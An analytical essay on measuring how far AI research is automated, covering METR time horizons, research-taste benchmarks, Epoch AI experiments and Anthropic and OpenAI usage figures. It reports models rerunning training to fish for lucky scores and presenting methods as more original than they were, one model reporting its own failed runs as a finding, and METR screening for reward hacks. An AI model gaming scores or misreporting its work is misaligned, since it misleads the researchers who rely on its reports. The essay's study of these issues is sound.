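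Progress in the first year probably looks faster than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks between two and thirty minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs to improve only a little to do thirty-minute ones. Going from thirty minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder. The Claude models passed through the easier range in the first of those two years, so the three doublings in the second year are better evidence that the time horizon doubles every four months.

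METR also changed its tasks in January 2026, enlarging the suite from 170 to 228 and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, so the estimated growth between them was faster. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

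That is a modest shift, and the trend has held up in other checks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that no human tester completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months of progress at four months per doubling. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

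*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the faster trend in time horizons, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets and they could no longer scale it up so cheaply. Readers discussing the essay noticed that the 80 percent horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower growth since OpenAI's o3, though from a higher level. The 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 was roughly on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2 even though its 50 percent horizon had jumped, which some took as a sign of measurement noise. The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's newest figures showed horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

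### Longer tasks, weaker measurements

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if its suite contains enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. Its 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that she did not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR has often had to guess how long people would need for them. Her METR colleague David Rein also stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy," according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

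The estimates also became more sensitive to how the data were analysed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a statistical method for keeping estimates from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on older ones. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview that spring, it could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

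On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with new tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The models still did worse than people on tasks that call for judgement.

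But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because to have three people attempt one 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 120 hours of skilled work to get a single point on the chart, and some of them might fail. The update therefore covers longer tasks, but its measurements are less solid than the original ones, which relied much more on timing people who had done the work. The update also covers only public models, and companies use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company did.

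### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score most of the answers. The people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, much like a new hire. METR says most real work is messier than these tasks. In its follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on the tasks its own researchers give to agents. The agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex programming tasks in inference (the running of finished models). A success rate of 46 percent would put the 50 percent horizon at a little under three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. METR's use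 of newcomers may explain much or even all of the gap, since a researcher who already knows the code would finish many of METR's tasks far sooner.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap discredits METR's chart. He thinks tests that a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. At 80 percent success, he puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's. Estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam made these estimates by converting scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into time horizons, so they are not METR's own measurements, and he acknowledges the objection that the index may be a poor basis for this. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, which would make any agent look worse. Even so,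 his comparison is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI.

### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same small research problem. The model receives a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, without the specialised chips that companies use for frontier models. It has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People supply the program, the goal and the checks. Clark gives the average results:

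| Who | Date | Average speedup | Time for a run that used to take an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, in 4 to 8 hours | – | 4× | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× | 21 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× | 2 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× | 1.2 minutes |

Anthropic concludes that in this part of research Claude went from very helpful to superhuman in under a year. It adds in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. An agent would find little to improve in a program that an engineer had already tuned for months. The test can still be used to compare successive models on identical code, and the difference between them is large.

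The comparison with people is weaker. Anthropic expects a skilled person to reach the fourfold figure within a working day, so it is a poor guide to what the same person could reach in a month. PostTrainBench, which Clark also describes, sets a much harder human standard. Agents train each of four small open models to do better on a given benchmark, and the results are compared with the versions that the models' own developers released. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 percent, about half the developers' 51 percent, even though they again had a goal and an automatic score. Whether AI counts as superhuman at specified research can therefore depend on whether it is compared with one researcher working for a day at most or with a professional team developing a product.

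Agents do best at reproducing research that has already been done. In CORE-Bench, they receive the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. The best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved.

### Supervising a strong model with a weaker one

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents had more freedom. The agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers use this problem as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

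The experiment measures success between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong one, trained on correct answers, gets 80. A method that recovers 23 percent of the gap brings the strong model to 64.6 percent, and one that recovers 97 percent brings it to 79.4.

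Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97 percent by proposing hypotheses, testing them, sharing findings with one another and trying again. The agents worked for 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which is cheap for research. They also worked much longer than the people did, ten times as long if the two researchers put in 40 hours each.

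People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and according to Clark, a researcher also gave the agents a direction to start from. Within those limits, the agents designed every experiment themselves. This is at least AL4 on the scale of automation levels, and it includes work that people did in earlier tests, such as deciding what to try after a failure.

The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because the agents had found methods that suited the particular small models and data they were working with. The experiment also relied on correct answers, which the researchers used to calculate the ceiling. People who one day supervise an AI system more capable than themselves will often not have those answers, so they will not be able to use such a score to judge which of the agents' methods works.

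### What a fixed score does

When results can be scored automatically, an agent can make up for mediocre ideas by testing many of them. Suppose one idea in fifty works. A researcher who tests five ideas in a week has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one that works, while agents that test 150 ideas of the same quality have a 95 percent chance. Without a score, a person would have to review all 150 results, which would take up the time saved on experiments.

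Testing many ideas also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods are equally good and each measurement has a random error of two points, the highest-scoring method will appear about five points better than it is. Researchers can correct for this by testing the winner again on fresh data. Faults in the scoring itself are harder to correct for, because a long search tends to find those too. METR therefore checks for reward hacks, in which an agent gets the points without doing the task, before it publishes a time horizon. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and then several people review them.

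Models are also trained more on this kind of work than on any other. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in code and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Experiments with automatic scores therefore test AI where its training has been most effective, so they overstate how well it would do at research in general.

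That would matter less if most AI research could be scored. Anthropic and Clark both argue that much of it can, since big ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If they are right, agents could take over most of the hours of work in AI R&D without ever getting good at choosing problems. People would still set the aims, but much of their control would depend on how well they wrote the scores, because an agent that is 52 times better at reaching a goal would be just as effective when the goal is badly written.

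## Experiments on whether AI can judge what research is worth doing

People in the field most often name research judgement as the part of AI design that will stay human. The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) named open-ended planning and novelty, along with reliability and certain kinds of reasoning, as obstacles to automating their work. They all expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging. Agents now do much of that implementation, but in June 2026 Anthropic still saw "large performance gaps" when Claude had to choose the goals itself.

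Good judgement about which research is worth doing is valuable because computing power is scarce. *TastyBench*, a proposed benchmark for research taste, cites a warning from the forecast *AI 2027* that hardware shortages and slow experiments would soon hold research back unless the selection of experiments improved. This judgement also matters for control, because whoever decides what is worth doing sets the direction of the work. A company needs people to make these decisions until AI can make them well, after which people will make them only if the company chooses to keep them in that role.

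Judgement is hard to measure because a researcher who picks one project over another seldom finds out what the rejected project would have produced. Every test needs a substitute for that missing outcome, and the results depend heavily on which substitute is used.

### The next step in a real investigation

Anthropic built a test from 129 sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to work on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, the researcher had at some point taken a detour that led the work off track for a while. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the suggested step was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred the step suggested by Claude Opus 4.5,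 Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and the one suggested by Claude Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researchers had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that the model had overtaken them. Suppose a researcher and an equally good colleague each choose well half the time, independently of each other, and the judge tosses a coin when both choose well or both choose badly. On moments picked because the researcher chose badly, the colleague will win 75 percent of the time without being any better. A real colleague would probably win less often, since a situation that misleads one expert tends to mislead others. Still, a model could score 64 percent on such moments and be worse than the researchers overall.

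Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. This figure is biased in the other direction, because the imaginary colleague would win only 25 percent of those. If every decision belonged to one of these two kinds, and the 20 percent held for Mythos Preview too, its overall record would be

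win rate = 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

where d is the share of decisions that are detours. If a researcher goes wrong at one decision in five, the model wins 29 percent of the time. It would draw level only if about 68 percent of the researcher's decisions were detours, which is hard to believe of anyone Anthropic employs.

Anthropic says the test does not compare people and models on equal terms, and it uses the human choice as a yardstick for comparing one model with the next. The test is more informative for that purpose because each model faced the same moments. The improvement between November and April is about 17 of the 129 moments, and chance could move either percentage by eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

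The judge is another weakness. It compared a researcher's step that was known to have led to a disappointing result with a model's step that nobody had tried. A Claude model may also be biased toward the way other Claude models reason. The result on the strong moments rules out a judge that always sides with the AI, but not one with a milder bias. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) avoids relying on untested options by following both choices at a decision point to the end and scoring the outcomes with an automatic grader. It also filters out choices so obvious that a judge can make them without seeing the task. The method works only where a grader exists, which excludes many of the open-ended investigations that Anthropic wanted to study.

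### Choosing experiments on a set problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models' research judgement by the results it produced. Models worked on eight new AI research problems, including choosing pre-training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model described an experiment, and a fixed coding agent wrote all the code, ran it on one H100 (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and reported back. The model then decided what to try next, and this repeated until it had used 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best of their attempts on each problem served as the human standard.

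The main measure is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, the model would need about 17 hours of experiments to match the expert's final result after 40. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and about $9,100 for an expert.

This is the best evidence that AI can already outdo experts at one part of research judgement. Since December 2025, the measure has doubled every three months for frontier models. The quality of the final result, regardless of how long it took to reach, has doubled only about every 14.6 months and is not accelerating. So models are rapidly getting better at reaching a good result with few experiments, but the results they end up with are improving much more slowly.

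Jaffe and Sherburn also checked where the models' ideas came from. None of the 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. Some used standard recipes, some combined published methods, and a few modified one. The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72 percent combined published methods and 8 percent modified one. Both the experts and the models did well on problems like these without original ideas.

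The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later threw out any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily build on an improvement that was due to chance.

The problems were also unusually clear because the models could see a reliable score for everything they tried. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four problems, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had kept their scores. But a drop is still plausible because models without a score have to work out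 for themselves what counts as progress. In almost every run they built their own test, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

### Judging proposals that nobody has carried out

*TasteVal* gives models a problem to work on, while *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether they can tell which projects are worth starting. It asks them to compare proposals for AI safety research. The work came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, but it tested models from eight developers.

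Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to questions like those that motivate real projects. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched that researcher's preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent.

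Even that 60 percent may be partly luck. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 percent, and all the other models scored within that range. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the luckiest of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score almost exactly 60 percent. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved similarly when it had to score proposals one at a time, which would not be expected if it were only guessing.

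Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents' work. With so few pairs, the ranking of individual models means little. But if the ability to judge proposals came with general ability as an agent, models like these should have done clearly better than chance.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the failures to biases that have little to do with research. Models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Developers can probably correct faults like these, so the low scores may understate the models' ability to judge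 research.

The human standard is not very solid either. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. The 77 percent comes only after discussion and after Baig and colleagues had dropped the uncertain judgements and the close calls. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had put in enough effort to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record what the researchers liked, and a model with better judgement would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

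### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has given models the kind of work its staff do, including planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, which covered models up to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Those two led with 65 percent of the required points. They suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

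A manager would have sent back every one of those pieces of work, so a score of 65 percent does not mean that 65 percent of the job is automated. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing tasks as models master them keeps the test hard but hides some of the progress.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Benchmarks of general ability are evidently a poor guide to how well a model will do this work. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

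Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that let AI choose between research plans would therefore be likely to favour the AI's plans even when its researchers' plans were better, without anyone having decided that it should. The finding is also a reason to trust Anthropic's next-step test less, because a Claude model compared other Claude models' suggestions with people's. *TASTE* could not show such a bias, because AI wrote all of its proposals.

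In another Epoch AI experiment, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The experiment compared their results with a method that people had recently published in a paper neither model had seen. After an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, Sol achieved 15 percent of that paper's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none. Sol seems to have got its result by copying earlier methods. Both models reran almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, the models disclosed little or nothing about this and presented their methods as more original than they were.

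One paper is a small sample, and the test was harsh because Epoch AI chose a human project that had worked. Many human researchers would also fail to find a publishable method in 3,000 hours of chip time. The misleading write-ups seem more serious, because a research lead who relied on them would have backed a useless method and could have avoided the mistake only by checking the runs.

### Whether judgement can be trained

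Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", one that models fail at for a time and then get good at. It points out that models once struggled to explain why a joke is funny or work out what another person believes, but learned to do both. *TasteVal* supports this view as it applies to choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn add that AI companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste. If the improvement so far is a by-product of general progress, deliberate training could speed it up.

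AI may struggle to learn research judgement because it lacks the quick, checkable score that reinforcement learning relies on. A research direction may take months to pay off, and by then it is hard to tell whether the direction, the execution or luck was responsible. Baig and colleagues give the examples of forecasting the risks of future AI systems and detecting deception, which depends on knowing what a model believes and intends.

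Human opinion can replace the missing score, but it takes a lot of time to collect. Going by the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, the 92 pairs in *TASTE* took about 90 hours of researchers' time. Training on such labels would also teach a model to predict what researchers like, and would penalise it for backing a good idea that most of them underrate. *TastyBench* instead uses the speed at which a paper collects citations. This requires no labelling, but citations take time to arrive, and a topic can attract them by being popular as well as by being good.

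The outcomes of experiments are a more promising source of training data. A company runs many experiments, and a model that can predict their results can help identify the ones not worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments. The simplest prediction is that each experiment will score the same as the last one, and random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. Models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of that simple prediction and the limit, and on the current trend they will have closed 90 percent of it by October 2030. This part of judgement can therefore be scored and is improving, but slowly by the standards of the field.

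Both views may be right about different decisions. Models are improving fast at choosing the next experiment on a known problem, where feedback comes within hours. Nobody has shown similar progress at choosing the problem itself. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the experts on the four *TasteVal* problems with visible scores but scored near chance on *TASTE*. The two tests differ in too many ways for this to settle the matter, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if progress depended on feedback. In that case, AI would learn to steer capabilities research, where scores are plentiful, before safety research.

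### How much judgement ordinary progress needs

Anthropic responds to people who think judgement matters most by arguing that most progress is incremental and needs little of it. It says that even if Claude never acquires good judgement, people could spend most of their time setting direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. Each researcher would then direct far more work than before, and progress would still accelerate.

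Some independent evidence supports this. The researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 regarded hypotheses and planning as vital, but their descriptions suggested that these took up relatively little of a project's time. The experts in *TasteVal* also got their results by recombining known methods.

But incremental research requires more judgement than this argument implies. Researchers have to decide whether a two-point improvement is real, whether a run failed because of the model or the set-up, and whether a method works or its result was luck. GPT-6 Astra misjudged why a run failed in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, and Fable 5 exploited lucky runs. These decisions come up every day, and an agent that gets them wrong will carry the errors into its later work.

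As agents produce more, people also have more decisions to make about which research is worth doing. Anthropic reports that its employees' work with Claude has led to far more new ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so somebody has to turn down a growing number of them. If the researchers can't keep up, the obvious remedy is to let a model make the first selection, and the company could do that long before any model judged proposals as well as its researchers do.

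## What company records show about who does the work

A model that can do a research task in an experiment may not be used for it at work. Its use depends on whether a company trusts it with the task and how much checking the result needs. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much companies have actually automated, and propose other metrics for tracking it. Companies hold most of the records needed for these metrics. Anthropic published figures from its own records in June and September 2026, and OpenAI did so in September. Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers do not appear to have released anything comparable.

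Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the agents they describe, and each decided for itself what to count and what to publish. Toner and colleagues complain that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Both companies explain roughly how they produced their numbers, which matters because Anthropic can look 26 percent automated or more than 80 percent automated, depending on what it counts.

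### Lines of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production and calculates what share it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is probably a little low, because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that other programs generated.

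The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude wrote 80 percent of those, the other 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. If Claude wrote 90 percent, the other 80 lines would be slightly less than that output. So these figures don't establish that people at Anthropic write much less code than they used to. Some clearly do (one employee had not written any for about five months), but much of Claude's code may be in addition to what people write.

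Claude does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had long put off this kind of cleanup and probably would not have assigned someone to it for four years, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would be wrong.

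Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because a line count measures quantity, not quality. METR (2026) similarly notes that code output is hard to convert into research productivity. The gap between the two seems wide. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that it did not yet believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI.

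Line counts are an even worse guide to control, because ten lines in a grading program can change what the next model learns to pursue, while ten thousand lines in an internal dashboard may change nothing important.

### Sessions without corrections

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code does what its staff ask. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

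A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly accomplished the user's task without needing corrections. The success rate therefore depends partly on the user, because a session can go without corrections when nobody checked the work. If an agent gets 60 percent of its tasks right and users correct every mistake, the measured success rate is 60 percent. If users check only half of the sessions, the rate could rise to 80 percent, unless the Claude model catches the mistakes they missed.

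Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the course of a year. Better models could explain this, and so could less attentive users. The experiments described earlier leave little doubt that the models got much better, so that probably explains a good part of the decline. Users also choose what to delegate, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can shift the success rate in the short term.

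OpenAI defines success differently. A task can count as a success even if a researcher had to step in. The company's analysis uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, and it excludes cases where the outcome is uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one intervention. Many of those tasks would not count as successes under Anthropic's definition, so the two companies' success rates can't be compared. The interventions are also some evidence of control, since researchers were following long tasks closely enough to redirect them.

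### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known figure compares how long agents run with how long people work. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the hours that agents run and dividing by eight. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the people's total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day and explains that the total includes subagents, which other agents start to do part of a job.

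By this measure, agents put in about 76 percent of all the hours worked, since 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays are theirs. But an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's. If an agent starts four subagents and all five run for five hours, they add 25 hours to the total, whether or not they produce a working experiment. OpenAI's use of agents to monitor training runs, among other kinds of work, grew notably this year, and an agent that watches a run overnight can add as many hours as one that wrote the code for it. On the other hand, an agent can write in an hour what would take a person most of a day. The ratio of 3.1 could therefore overstate or understate the agents' contribution.

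Agent use also varies widely between researchers. In mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out how suddenly the median had risen. On OpenAI's chart, it is close to zero in February, reaches about $150 by June, stays there into July, and then climbs to roughly $600 by late August. Spending is an imperfect measure of work because it also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

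In a separate article on how agents are changing work, OpenAI writes that its average engineer now generates 99 percent of their output tokens with Codex, its coding agent. This figure compares engineers' use of Codex with their use of ChatGPT, so it would be the same even if they wrote most of their code by hand.

OpenAI's researchers are asking each other for help less often, which is a more convincing sign of change. Posts have declined in one of their main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people where posts have risen to match. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Nobody designed these numbers to measure automation, so they are harder to inflate. An Anthropic employee described each request that goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration".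 Losing these conversations may also weaken researchers' understanding of the research infrastructure, since they keep it up by explaining the infrastructure to one another.

Outsiders can check a little of this because the code for Codex is public. Epoch AI examined the timing of individual engineers' contributions to see whether they were writing more code per day, and had AI judges estimate the effort involved. It treats those estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

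### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index, published in September, is the most direct attempt so far to measure who does the work. Its unit is the task, and it uses the automation levels from AL0 to AL5. IT之家 describes how the company made it:

1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.
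2. It grouped these into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work in each category.
4. A separate Claude model acted as judge and assigned the automation levels.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or higher, so at least 64 percent was at AL3 itself, where AI collaborates but people still make the decisions. None was at AL5.

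| What is counted | Company and date (2026) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| R&D work in which AI at least collaborates | Anthropic, August | over 90% |
| Lines of merged code | Anthropic, May | over 80% |
| Hours worked by people and agents together | OpenAI, mid-August | about 76% |
| R&D work that AI leads | Anthropic, August | about 26% |
| R&D work that AI does autonomously | Anthropic, August | none |

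The 26 percent is the most informative of these figures about control, but it depends partly on how the categories are weighted. If all 378 detailed categories count equally, AI leads about 98 of them, and restarting crashed jobs counts as much as choosing the next model's architecture. Weighting the categories by their consequences would probably lower the figure, because a company tends to hand over work first where mistakes do less harm. Each category also has a single rating but covers about 40 of the sampled tasks on average, so an agent may have handled some tasks entirely by itself even though no category reached AL5.

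The list of tasks dates from July, when agents had already changed what the company worked on. New work can raise AI's share of tasks even if people hand nothing over. For example, a company might have 100 tasks, of which AI leads one. If agents make 34 new tasks worth doing, such as long-postponed cleanup, and AI leads all of them, it now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 percent, while people still do the original 99. Anthropic's figure must also reflect a good deal of real delegation, but the share alone can't separate delegated work from new work.

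The judge, a Claude model, may also be biased. Agents log nearly everything they do, while a researcher may settle the design of an experiment over lunch and leave no record, so a judge that works from documents would give the agent too much of the credit. This is a more likely source of bias than Claude models' known preference for their own work, which Epoch AI's tests showed, because the judge has to decide who did a task rather than how well it went.

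The line between AL3 and AL4 is also a matter of interpretation. If the judge misclassifies one in ten cases at each level, it will move more work up to AL4 than down to AL3, because there is much more work at AL3. A reported 26 percent would then correspond to a true share of about 21 percent. The February figure is some evidence that the judge errs less often than that. If half of the work was at AL3 at the time, that error rate would have put about 5 percent at AL4, and Anthropic reported less than 1 percent. None of these problems seems large enough to account for the whole rise, so Claude almost certainly leads much more of Anthropic's research than it did in the winter, though how much more is quite uncertain.

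Anthropic presents the index as verifiable by outside evaluators. 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains that this would require a method shared by different companies and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has begun working with evaluators embedded in its offices. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR's conclusions are consistent with the index, at least on full autonomy. As Globaia summarises them, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

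### Where the computing power goes

Anthropic's September publication also includes a breakdown of computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it chose this measure because computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can count chip-hours, but assessing an automation level always requires judgement. How a company divides its chips also shows its priorities better than its mission statement does.

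In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety research. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate. It leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the computing power used by the classifiers that screen Claude's use. Safety research also needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so 6 percent of the computing power could support a much larger share of the researchers.

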